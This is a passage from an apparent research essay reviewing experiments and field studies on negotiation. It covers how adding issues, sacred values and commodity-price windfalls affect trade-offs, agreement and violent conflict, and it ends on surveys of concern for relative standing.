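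Arnold and O'Connor came close to doing this. Their other version of the class trip had seven issues, but the middle deal was still worth 650 points to each side and the best trade was still worth 1,000. Students with three issues averaged 789 points each, capturing about 40% of the possible improvement on the middle deal, while those with seven averaged 737, capturing about 25%. The seven-issue group had also set lower goals before they started, averaging 806 points instead of 920. Time pressure probably doesn't explain their lower scores, because they took an average of 19 minutes out of the 30 allowed.

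In four experiments, Warsitzka had participants negotiate over either five or nine issues, which had invented names such as Rhodinium. Warsitzka and four colleagues later published the work as *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022). They found that people sort issues into small packages and deal with one package at a time. With more issues, people make more packages, and two issues that would make a good trade are more likely to end up in different packages. In one experiment, pairs with nine issues made an average of 4.1 packages that contained no possible trade, compared with 1.5 for pairs with five.

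Leuphana University's *Negotiation Research* (2022) gives an example from the workplace. An employer cares most about a 40-hour week and an employee cares most about working from home, so each can give way on the other's priority. But if they discuss working from home together with childcare, the employee has nothing to offer within that package, because both issues matter to the employee and neither matters much to the employer.

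To check whether the packages were the cause, Warsitzka ran another experiment that controlled which issues were packaged together. Pairs with more issues did better than pairs with fewer when the issues within each package could be traded for one another, but worse when the tradable issues were in separate packages.

Knowing what the other side wants does not solve this problem. Warsitzka asked people to propose deals to a simulated partner, then showed them the partner's points and let them try again. The quality of their trades, on a scale from −16 to 16, rose from 2.9 to 7.0 with five issues but only from 3.6 to 4.4 with nine, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

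Warsitzka advises negotiators to concentrate on three or four core issues, according to Leuphana University. People who have more to settle might do better by deliberately choosing how to group the issues into packages. In the two experiments in *Structuring success* (2026), pairs with many issues reached better joint outcomes when they grouped them than when they discussed everything at once, but only if they left every package open until they had agreed on the whole deal, so that they could still trade between packages.

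### A smaller share of a larger gain

A lower percentage of the possible joint gain can still be a larger amount. Suppose a pair gets 85% of the possible gain, and adding an issue would lower this to 83%. The pair still gains more if the new issue raises the possible total by more than 2.4%. A sixth issue worth as much as each of the first five would raise that total by 20%.

Warsitzka tested this with 180 pairs. Some negotiated five issues, and others negotiated nine issues with the same possible point total. The remaining pairs negotiated nine issues with twice that possible total, either because each issue had more possible settlements or because each settlement was worth twice as many points. The last two columns compare each group's average with the result of choosing the middle option on every issue.

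| Version | Highest possible joint points | Average joint points | Gain over the middle deal | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 issues | 126,000 | 114,705 | 20,705 | 65% |
| 9 issues, same total | 126,000 | 110,432 | 16,432 | 51% |
| 9 issues, more settlements for each | 252,000 | 215,522 | 27,522 | 43% |
| 9 issues, double points | 252,000 | 224,913 | 36,913 | 58% |

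Pairs with twice as much to gain got nearly twice as many points as the five-issue pairs. Most of that increase required no skill, because the middle deal was worth twice as much. But these pairs also gained more through trading, even though they achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement.

They also overlooked many more good deals. By Warsitzka's efficiency scores, about 1,400 of the roughly 59,000 possible agreements were Pareto improvements on the average five-issue agreement. With nine issues and more possible settlements for each, about 20 million of 387 million were. So adding issues can make both sides better off while leaving them further from the Pareto frontier. Adding issues that bring no new value, as in the second row, only makes the negotiation harder.

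### Satisfaction with the result

People may be less happy with a deal that is worth more. *The agony of opportunity in negotiation* (Naquin, 2003) compared people who negotiated four issues with people who negotiated eight. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When More is Less*, those with eight created more value but were significantly less satisfied. They spent more time thinking about how they might have done better, because more issues gave them more ways to imagine a better deal.

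Naquin measured satisfaction right after the negotiation, so the disappointment may not have lasted. Arnold and O'Connor also point out that the eight-issue version offered more possible profit, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from the number of issues alone. The Program on Negotiation warns that dissatisfied people might fail to settle. Warsitzka and colleagues found no relation between the number of issues and impasses, which counts against this, but people can sign an agreement and regret it later.

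In interviews for *"The more, the merrier" or "less is more"?* (Geiger and Hüffmeier, 2020), 46 business negotiators said extra issues added both complexity and room for concessions. Sellers saw benefits in adding issues, while buyers were less sure.

### Redefining the issues

Negotiators outside the laboratory can also change what the issues are. Jang, Choi and Loewenstein (2021), in *Integration Through Redefinition*, describe teachers and a school board who began talks with 14 proposed issues. Only five reached the final contract unchanged. The two sides dropped four, split two and altered the rest. Yet Jang and colleagues reviewed 330 negotiation studies from 1990 to 2005 and found only six in which participants could redefine the issues.

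They therefore designed a negotiation in which this was possible. A company called Griggs makes lights containing five bulbs each, at a cost of $30 per light. Healey, an outdoor equipment company, wants to buy 2,000 of them. The obvious issue is the price, but Healey needs only 6,000 individual bulbs. These cost Griggs $4 each and are worth up to $11 each to Healey, so selling bulbs instead of whole lights creates a joint gain of $42,000. Griggs also wants 20 bicycles for its staff, which Healey makes. Selling them directly to Griggs creates another $21,360. When Jang and colleagues asked 168 students what they would negotiate about, only one listed custom lights or bicycles.

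In the first experiment, 69 pairs negotiated with different limits on what Healey could pay for each light. A limit of $28 was too low to cover Griggs's costs for the standard light. A limit of $33 left a little room for a deal on price, and $38 left plenty.

| Healey's limit per light | Pairs that redefined the issues | Pairs that met both sides' interests | Average joint gain beyond a price-only deal | Average total joint gain |
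|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28 | 83% | 54% | $16,840 | $12,840 |
| $33 | 54% | 17% | $10,930 | $16,930 |
| $38 | 24% | 71% | $3,264 | $19,264 |

Pairs with no acceptable price were the most likely to look for something else to trade, and those with the most room on price were the least likely. Jang and colleagues infer that people stop searching once they have a good enough deal. To compare the groups, they subtracted the joint gain that a price-only deal would have produced. When that gain is added back, as in the last column, the pairs with the highest limit did best. More room on price made a satisfactory agreement easier to reach but gave people less reason to look for larger gains.

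Three pairs with a $28 limit and six with a $33 limit reached no agreement, so the threat of failure did not always lead people to a new idea. Jang and colleagues had also written both of the better deals into the instructions. The experiment included spare bicycles that could be sold, but real parties who cannot agree on a price may have nothing else to sell.

The second experiment used the $33 limit and included 264 usable results. Jang and colleagues told some pairs to keep in mind their interests, meaning their underlying reasons for negotiating, and told others to focus on either an ambitious target or the worst deal they would accept. Of the pairs who focused on interests, 60% redefined the issues, compared with 39% and 44% of the other two groups, and 41% met both sides' interests, compared with 23% and 26%.

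Price-only deals were worth $6,000 to the two companies together, while deals that redefined the issues averaged $27,287. The value of the redefined deals varied so much that the three groups' average joint gains did not differ significantly. Even among the pairs who focused on interests, four in ten either settled on price alone or reached no deal.

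## Experiments on conflicts over values rather than interests

Griggs and Healey were willing to trade anything for a good enough offer, and logrolling depends on that willingness. People who think a proposal is wrong may refuse to trade at all, in which case adding another issue does not help them.

### Negotiating from interests or from values

*The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen, 2000) compared negotiations over interests with negotiations over what is right, and also studied disputes over which answer to a problem is correct. According to the appendix to Harinck's thesis *Conflict issues matter* (2001), the participants' instructions determined which kind of dispute they were in.

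People who negotiated over values seemed to have an advantage over people who negotiated over interests, because they held weaker fixed-pie beliefs and were more motivated to cooperate. (Schuster and colleagues later cited this study as finding the reverse, that people were less motivated to cooperate in value conflicts.) In a second study, however, people who negotiated over interests made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes than either of the other groups. A field study found the same difference.

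The fixed-pie belief explained many of the missed deals in the class trip experiments, but it can't explain these missed deals. If anything, the people who held the belief less strongly made fewer trades, although separate studies measured the beliefs and the trades. These people may have seen that a trade was possible but not wanted to make it.

Harinck and De Dreu then studied impasses in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), varying both the subject of the dispute and the time pressure. Pairs with plenty of time reached early impasses more often than pairs in a hurry. These impasses helped people negotiating over interests, who did little to look for joint gains beforehand and much more afterward. People negotiating over values made no such change, so the gap in joint outcomes between the two groups was widest when there was plenty of time. Giving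 the parties longer to explore their options therefore helped most where the conflict was over interests.

This can happen even when the two sides' values are not opposed. In the task Schuster and colleagues used, each participant managed a travel company and had to agree with another company on four of twelve hotel sites. In the value version, one company wanted to protect the environment and the other wanted to respect local traditions. In the utility version, one company's customers wanted nightlife and the other's wanted seclusion. Some sites suited one company, some suited the other, and neither company preferred the rest. The best deals combined sites that one company wanted with sites that the other wanted.

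*Whatever We Negotiate Is Not What I Like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two earlier experiments, with 176 and 310 people. People who negotiated from values were more averse to trade-offs and offered more compromises. In the second experiment, they reached lower joint outcomes. They also saw the dispute as a clash of values, although protecting nature and respecting traditions are quite compatible.

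The later experiment, with 253 people, only partly repeated this result. Value-driven negotiators did not make significantly fewer trade-offs, but they more often proposed sites that neither company preferred, in an average of 2.7 out of 8 proposals compared with 1.7 for the others. Schuster and colleagues suggest that someone acting on values tries to limit the harm on each issue instead of seeking the best overall result. The exercise in integrative thinking, which encouraged people to be collaborative, curious and creative, did not lead value-driven negotiators to propose more trades.

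These experiments involve mild value conflicts. The participants acted on a company's code of values, not their own convictions, and they had a table showing how many points each site was worth. Someone who believes that building on a site would be a crime has no such scores for comparing sites.

### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who refuse to bargain over certain values at all. He and his colleagues defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and will not even compare with ordinary goods. A proposal to exchange a sacred value for such goods is a taboo trade-off. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) summarizes an experiment in which people considered either a routine exchange, such as paying someone to clean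 a house, or a taboo one, such as buying and selling human organs. Those who considered the taboo exchange were angrier, judged anyone who would permit it more harshly, and were more willing to cut off contact with that person.

One simple model treats a sacred value as an ordinary preference with an enormous weight. In this model, a villager might rank outcomes first by whether the river stays undammed and consider the harvest only to break ties. No amount of grain will persuade the villager to accept a dam. But the villager still slightly prefers a dam with 5 extra units of grain to a dam without them, so offering grain should do no harm.

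Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) suggests a different model, in which such values are absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. One of those rules may forbid selling, in which case the offer of grain adds a second wrong and can make the deal worse. Experiments can distinguish the two models by adding money to a deal that people already reject.

### Peace deals between Israelis and Palestinians

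*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but Ginges and colleagues used the term "moral absolutists" only for those who ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. By this measure, 46% of the settlers were absolutists who would never give up any part of the "Land of Israel". Another 54% of the students were absolutists who held sacred both Jerusalem and the right of return, which is the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

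Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third read a basic version, a third read it with an added benefit, and a third read it with a concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values. There were two such sets of deals for each population, and every deal included a Palestinian state alongside Israel.

| Participants | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
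|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognizes the legitimacy of the right of return but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for all wrongs done to them |
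| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognizes the legitimacy of the right of return |

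The added benefit made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal, as a bargaining theorist would expect. Absolutists in all three populations became angrier and more supportive of violence. This backfire effect contradicts the model in which people simply give a sacred value a very large weight. It also occurred with benefits other than cash, since the added benefit in two of the six experiments was peace.

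The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would react with intense anger and disgust, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. If one person in five would otherwise have reacted this strongly, halving the odds would reduce that to about one in nine. The evidence for a change in settlers' average support for violence was weaker (p ≈ 0.06, one-sided), and Ginges and colleagues reported no corresponding fall for students.

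Participants who read about a symbolic concession, such as an apology, were no more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. The concessions therefore don't seem to have mattered because they suggested that the other side would keep its promises, and they may have mattered for their own sake.

The study does not show whether the size of the payment matters, because each experiment offered only one amount. At the time, $1 billion a year was about $140 for each Israeli. Absolutists may have found the sum insulting and might have reacted differently to a much larger one, although the same sum pleased the other settlers.

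### Iran's nuclear programme

People can come to hold something sacred within a few decades. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians recruited online whether Iran should stop developing nuclear energy. Fourteen per cent said it should not, however great the benefits of stopping.

Everyone then considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face further sanctions if it refused. Dehghani and colleagues found no significant difference between the reward and threat groups, so they combined them and compared them with people who had read the deal alone.

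Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, those who read about a reward or a threat expected more public anger and approved of the deal less. The evidence on anger is reasonably strong, but the result for approval was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on a two-sided one. Concern that the deal was a trick did not explain either result. Perhaps more surprisingly, neither the $40 billion reward nor the threat made a difference to people without the sacred value, who should have been possible to persuade.

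Dehghani and colleagues ran the same experiment with 579 other Iranians, replacing nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. Thirteen per cent held the weapons programme sacred, but rewards and threats did not backfire. The researchers point out that participants linked nuclear energy more closely than weapons to national value, religious duty and respect for Iran. However, only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the sacred value, so a backfire effect as large as the one for nuclear energy could have gone unnoticed. A direct test of whether the effect differed between the two experiments was not statistically significant for either anger or approval.

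The Iranian study extends the earlier finding but is not an independent replication, because three of its researchers had also worked on the Israeli and Palestinian study. The Iranian participants were highly educated internet users, 83% of them men. Sacred values were more common in Iran's rural provinces than in its big cities, so an online sample may well undercount them.

### Are sacred values a bargaining position?

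A negotiator who says that something is not for sale may be trying to raise the price. Tenbrunsel and colleagues distinguish this tactic from what they call pseudo-sacred issues, on which people sincerely hold a sacred value but trade it off when they are not in a position to stand on principle.

In one experiment, 212 business students negotiated in pairs over an area called the Great Mesa. A lumber company had bought the right to log four groves there, and a Native American tribe regarded the land as sacred. The pairs had to settle how many groves the company would log, by which method, and how many educational facilities it would provide for the tribe. Beforehand, some students wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, while the others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation.

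If a pair failed to agree, the dispute would go to court. In pairs with strong alternatives to agreement, each side thought it had a 25% chance of losing there. In the other pairs, each side thought the chance was 75%.

| Alternatives | Essay | Pairs with no agreement | Average joint outcome (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Principles | 21% | 5.20 |
| Strong | Approach | 4% | 5.57 |
| Weak | Principles | 0% | 5.48 |
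| Weak | Approach | 8% | 5.10 |

Thinking about principles harmed negotiations only when both sides had strong alternatives. The two groups with weak alternatives did not differ significantly. Each percentage comes from about 25 pairs, so 21% is about five failed negotiations.

A strong alternative to agreement improves a side's disagreement point, as the well did for the downstream village by making it less dependent on the channel. If Tenbrunsel and colleagues are right, growth in the option space that lets each side manage alone may make principled conflicts harder to settle, because more people can refuse a deal without losing much.

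It is much weaker evidence that sacred values are not really sacred. The students had nothing sacred at stake, and the scoring already assumed that the land had a price. The highest possible joint score in the point tables is 5.88 million, which requires the company to log all four groves by the gentler method and provide four educational facilities. A deal that saves every grove cannot score above 4.8 million, so a tribe that kept all its land would count as having negotiated badly.

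The tribe's alternative to a deal also put the sacred land at risk. If the tribe refused to compromise, it had a 75% chance of losing in court, so it would lose three of the four groves on average. A negotiator who gives up two groves to save the other two may still hold all four sacred. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognize that a weak alternative can threaten a sacred value more than a concession does. Their experiment therefore shows people protecting as much of the sacred land as they can, not selling it.

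In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) challenged protected values more directly by asking people to think of counterexamples to their own absolute rules, such as that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. People became somewhat less absolute. The probability of harm also mattered. In an example reported by Tenbrunsel and colleagues, people found distributing genetically engineered wheat more acceptable when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes that some people declare an absolute rule because they have not imagined the cases in which they would break it.

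Many of the people who tick the strictest box on a survey are probably exaggerating. But the settlers and students who ticked it responded to the added benefits in the opposite direction from their neighbours. If all of them were exaggerating, they should have responded in the same direction, only less strongly. Bluffing doesn't fit well either, because someone holding out for a better offer should be pleased to get one. A clever bluffer might keep up the act in a survey, but would have little reason to when answering anonymously about an imaginary deal. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if only some declared absolutists are sincere, and if even the sincere ones will weigh one sacred thing against another.

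### When the money is real

Hardly any participants stood to gain or lose by their answers. The Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians reported how they would feel about a hypothetical treaty or predicted how others would react, and none of them actually had to turn down $1,000 a year.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) came closer to a real sale. They gave 43 Americans 62 pairs of opposite statements, on subjects ranging from a preference for Coke or Pepsi to willingness to kill an innocent person. After choosing one statement from each pair, the participants could offer to reverse any answer for between $1 and $100, and had to sign the final list. On average, they put 59% of their answers up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%.

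For every pair of statements, more people were willing to sell their answer for real money than had said they would accept money to change the corresponding belief or behaviour. This doesn't necessarily mean that people overstate their principles in surveys, because the two offers differed. The hypothetical offer might require someone to disavow belief in God for life, whereas the real one required only a signature on a false statement, which a person could give without changing their belief.

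The refusals are not decisive either. Each participant received the average over all 62 items, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60 to the payment, and refusing cost little. A follow-up 6 to 14 months later provides stronger evidence. Participants gave the same answer 96% of the time on items they had refused to sell. They said they had decided 73% of those items by right and wrong, compared with 28% of the items they had been willing to sell. The values behind the refusals are at least stable, and they feel different to the people who hold them.

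*Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* provides the closest evidence on behaviour inside a negotiation. Negotiators who attached moral significance to the issue conceded less when the other side displayed anger and more when it displayed sadness. Offering a payment that offends one party could therefore do further damage, since that party's anger may make the other less willing to concede. No experiment described here has followed the full sequence from an offensive offer to a failed agreement between people who hold real sacred values.

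Dehghani and colleagues see confirmation in the Iranian government's decision to enrich more uranium and build more facilities as sanctions tightened. But a government may speed up a nuclear programme under pressure for ordinary strategic reasons, and the survey respondents did not make that decision.

### Which new options help

The most promising additions offer something of the same kind as what is being given up. Recognition and apology served this purpose in the peace deals, and some leaders have asked for them in similar terms. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should apologize for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", after which the two sides could negotiate over the right of return. Atran and Axelrod argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* that understanding an opponent's sacred values can therefore create openings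 for peace, though this will not work with every opponent. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) quotes the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad telling the same two researchers in 2009 that he would never accept a state of Israel.

Symbolic concessions cost little money, but they still require a side to compromise its principles. The third deal in the table required the students to give only recognition, not land, and that was enough to anger them. A concession that calms one side's absolutists may therefore enrage the other's. Ginges and colleagues tested how each population reacted to what it would receive and give, but they did not require anyone to find a package that both would sign.

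*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate the components of 256 possible deals, and found that both populations preferred 55 of the deals to the status quo. The most popular components included letting everybody move freely, opening the holy sites to all, releasing prisoners, and recognizing Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Deals with these components generally did better than deals that created an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

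Open access to holy sites is an option that serves both sides' values, since one person's prayer need not prevent another's. Freedom of movement is a practical benefit, and its popularity suggests that material improvements do not always backfire. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a deal can appeal to a population as a whole and still anger the absolutists within it. It may also matter whether a benefit looks like a normal part of living in peace or like compensation for giving something up.

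The parties can also separate their claims, so that each side's values prevail completely in some places. The hotel task rewarded this, but the value-driven negotiators still proposed more of the sites that suited nobody. Separation also fails when both sides hold the same place sacred, or when one side believes that nobody anywhere should do a certain thing. For example, an opponent of abortion gains little from a ban that applies only to people who already agree with it.

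People may also give way when they see that holding out endangers something else they care about. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) found that a concrete future threat to Israel's democracy could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes towards the conflict. The tribe in the Great Mesa faced a similar choice between things it wanted to protect, and neither group had to weigh a principle against money.

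Offering people money to compromise carries the greatest risk, but the risk depends on who receives the offer. Money worked on the settlers and students who opposed a compromise without holding the issue sacred, about half of each sample. A mediator who can't tell who holds the issue sacred might win over one half and provoke the other, which is also more likely to support violence.

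## Field data and surveys: windfalls, violence and relative standing

The Israelis and Palestinians who rejected $1 billion a year were responding to a hypothetical offer. To find out how real gains in wealth affect violent conflict, economists have studied changes in world commodity prices. When frost in Brazil pushes up the price of coffee, a coffee-growing district in Colombia gets richer for reasons unrelated to local politics. This is close to an experiment that increases wealth at random.

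### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used such price changes to study Colombia's civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They compared municipalities that produced a lot of coffee or oil with those that produced little, as world prices rose and fell from 1988 to 2005. If attacks rise from 10 to 13 a year in a coffee-growing town and from 10 to 11 in a town that grows none, the method attributes the extra 2 attacks to the change in the coffee price, assuming attacks would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both towns.

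In a 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas found that violence rose both when coffee income fell and when oil income rose. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, which they estimated caused 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13% in the average municipality that produced oil and an extra 27% in the average one that transported it.

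Dube and Vargas explain this with two opposing effects. A rise in income can increase wages, so people give up more by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). It can also give armed groups more to steal (the rapacity effect). Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, so a higher price mostly raises wages. Oil production needs expensive equipment but few workers, so a higher price mostly increases the amount worth stealing.

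A simple model shows how the two effects combine. In it, armed groups can seize a fixed sum R, share it equally among their members, and attract recruits until each member's share falls to the ordinary wage w. The number of fighters is then R/w. A coffee boom that raises wages by 20% and seizable income by 10% reduces the number of fighters by about 8%. An oil boom that raises seizable income by 30% and wages by 2% increases it by about 27%. If growth doubles both wages and seizable income, the number of fighters stays the same. On this account, growth makes a country more peaceful only if it raises wages proportionally more than seizable income.

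Dube and Vargas checked part of the mechanism directly. Wages fell in coffee areas when the coffee price collapsed, and the tax revenue of oil municipalities rose with the price of oil. Armed groups could exploit both changes. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum. They also drilled into pipelines to steal oil, and the mayors of six oil municipalities gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

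Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Satellite images showed no extra planting of coca, the raw material for cocaine, in coffee areas, as there would have been if farmers ruined by low coffee prices had switched crops and brought in the violence of the drug trade. Massacres and attacks on infrastructure also rose in oil areas, which is hard to explain if the violence came from paramilitaries the government had hired to guard the oil. The same pattern held for other exports. Violence fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose, and it increased with the prices of coal and gold.

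The size of the coffee effect is less certain than its direction, because coffee municipalities may grow other crops whose prices move at the same time. *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (2025) compares the Colombian study's published estimates with and without the prices of the four other crops. Including those prices shrinks the coffee effect by between a tenth and a third, depending on the measure of violence. The effect remains negative for all four measures, though for casualties it is only marginally significant in both sets of estimates.

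Comparing municipalities also cannot show how violence changed in Colombia as a whole, because the comparison cancels out anything that affected every municipality equally. And if a paramilitary unit leaves a quiet district to raid a pipeline, attacks rise in one place relative to the other even though the country has no more fighters.

### African mines

Minerals in Africa have had effects much like those of oil in Colombia. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, divided the continent into squares about 55 km across and combined the locations of mines for 14 minerals with records of conflict from 1997 to 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose, violence increased in the places that mined it. They estimate that the long rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries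 over those years, though this estimate extrapolates from local comparisons to whole countries.

Berman and colleagues also found that violence spreads when a fighting group controls a mining area, presumably because the group can use the mine's income to pay for fighting elsewhere. The mine also improves the group's disagreement point, which is what it gets if no settlement is reached, so a windfall in one district can make a settlement harder to reach in another.

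Policy seems to make some difference. Claire Lapique, in an article for the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, reports that the same researchers found anti-corruption and transparency measures beneficial in practice.

### The average across studies

Colombia and Africa are two cases from a large literature. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) found more than 350 quantitative studies of the subject and kept the 46 that used price changes as natural experiments. Of these, 37 had results that could be put on a common scale, which gave 88 estimates. Each number in the table is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when prices rise by one standard deviation.

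| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect in these studies | Average if true effects differ between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand or with simple tools | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types bundled together | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
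| All types, weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

Commodity prices have no detectable overall effect on conflict, but this result averages effects in opposite directions and would change if the types of commodity were weighted differently. Hand-dug minerals such as river diamonds are informative because they provide a lot of work, which discourages fighting, but are also small, valuable and easy to steal, which encourages it. The effect of theft appears to be slightly larger.

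Attacks are rare in most places, so an effect that is a small fraction of a standard deviation can be a large share of the usual number of attacks. In a 2020 draft, Blair and colleagues applied their farm estimate to coffee areas in Peru and Colombia and calculated that a 190% price rise between 1993 and 1998 would have reduced attacks by 55%. With the smaller estimate of −0.009, the same conversion gives a reduction of about 24%.

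The larger of those two estimates describes the studies in the sample, and very precise studies dominate it. The smaller one is a better guide to a new setting, but it is not statistically significant. Blair and colleagues also estimate how much the true effect of farm prices varies between settings. If the effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread they estimate, higher crop prices would increase conflict in roughly four out of ten settings. Some of these exceptions make sense. One study in the sample found that higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms did. Prices of crops that need little labour may affect conflict more like oil prices do.

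Farm prices also seemed to have no effect on the outbreak of full civil wars, which kill far more people than smaller conflicts. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) attributed this to how an earlier study measured prices. It used an index that averages world prices, weighted by each product's share of a country's exports, and updated those weights over time. Suppose a country exports only coffee, priced at 200, and cocoa, priced at 100. If coffee falls from half of exports to a quarter because farmers expect a war, the index (a geometric average) falls by 16% even though neither price has changed, so the approach of war can look like a price shock.

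Ciccone used the same data, on 118 low- and middle-income countries, but kept the weights constant. A one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices then cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30%. With changing weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and not statistically significant. This strengthens the case that higher farm income reduces even the worst conflicts, although the data only cover 1957 to 2007.

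### Who can reach the money

Coffee and oil differ in many ways besides the labour they need, so the strongest tests of the seizure mechanism compare similar resources. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei compared onshore and offshore oil in 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 (*Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, 2022). Both kinds depend heavily on capital, but onshore oil is easier to reach (VoxEU, *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*). Oil windfalls escalated conflict in countries rich in onshore oil and de-escalated it in countries rich in offshore oil.

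Andersen and colleagues think the reason is that a government can spend offshore income on its capacity to fight, while rebels can loot some onshore income. If so, offshore oil brings peace by making the government stronger. Rebels who stop fighting because they can no longer win may not have gained anything they wanted, much as the weaker party in Drexler's thousandfold expansion might give in to a grab without a fight.

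The two mechanisms can also operate through the same crop. Stoelinga (2023), in *Cultivation and competition in Colombia*, separated the income that coca brings to rural households from its value to armed groups. Higher household income reduced violence and kept more children in school. When coca became more valuable to armed groups, guerrillas moved into the area, and competition between them coincided with more violence. More children left school when joining an armed group promised better returns.

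These windfalls all expand people's options in a narrow way. A price rise increases the value of something people already produce, and it may disappear in a few years. It doesn't give the parties new issues on which to trade concessions or new compromises to consider, so the results do not show whether those kinds of expansion reduce violence. The studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed also measure mostly immediate effects, in countries that are on average much poorer than the rest of the world. A slow rise in wages over two generations, with courts and police to protect property, might have different effects. But the evidence on what happens when people have more money and little protection is good, and it comes from real conflicts in which people risked their lives.

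### Having more, or having more than others

In rich and peaceful countries, people are more likely to compete for rank than for assets such as pipelines. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to measure how much rank matters to people. In one question, respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would have given up half of their potential purchasing power to earn more than others.

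The answers varied widely depending on the good. Only about a fifth of respondents would choose two weeks of holiday when others had one, rather than four weeks when others had eight. Respondents cared most about rank when the good was physical attractiveness or praise from a supervisor.

Someone who would give up half their income for rank can still gain from general growth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln y − θ ln m, where y is their own income, m is what others earn, and θ measures how much others' incomes bother them. At θ = 0 only their own income matters, and at θ = 1 only the ratio does. Moving from the first world to the second doubles the person's own income once and other people's three times. The person prefers the first world if 3θ is greater than 1, so the half of the sample that preferred it had a θ above one-third. If everybody's income doubles, someone with a θ of one-third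 still gains two-thirds as much as if only their own had doubled. The holiday question uses the same ratios, so by this measure only about a fifth of the sample had a θ above one-third for time off.

In a second survey, published in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found health and safety among the least positional matters. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, they also found that respondents cared more about rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work. Public goods such as playgrounds were more positional than private ones, so rivalry between towns may persist even where rivalry between households is weak. Solnick and Hemenway found that age, gender and income had no significant influence on concern for rank, but another survey quoted in the same post found more concern for relative income among women and among students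 of economics and law.

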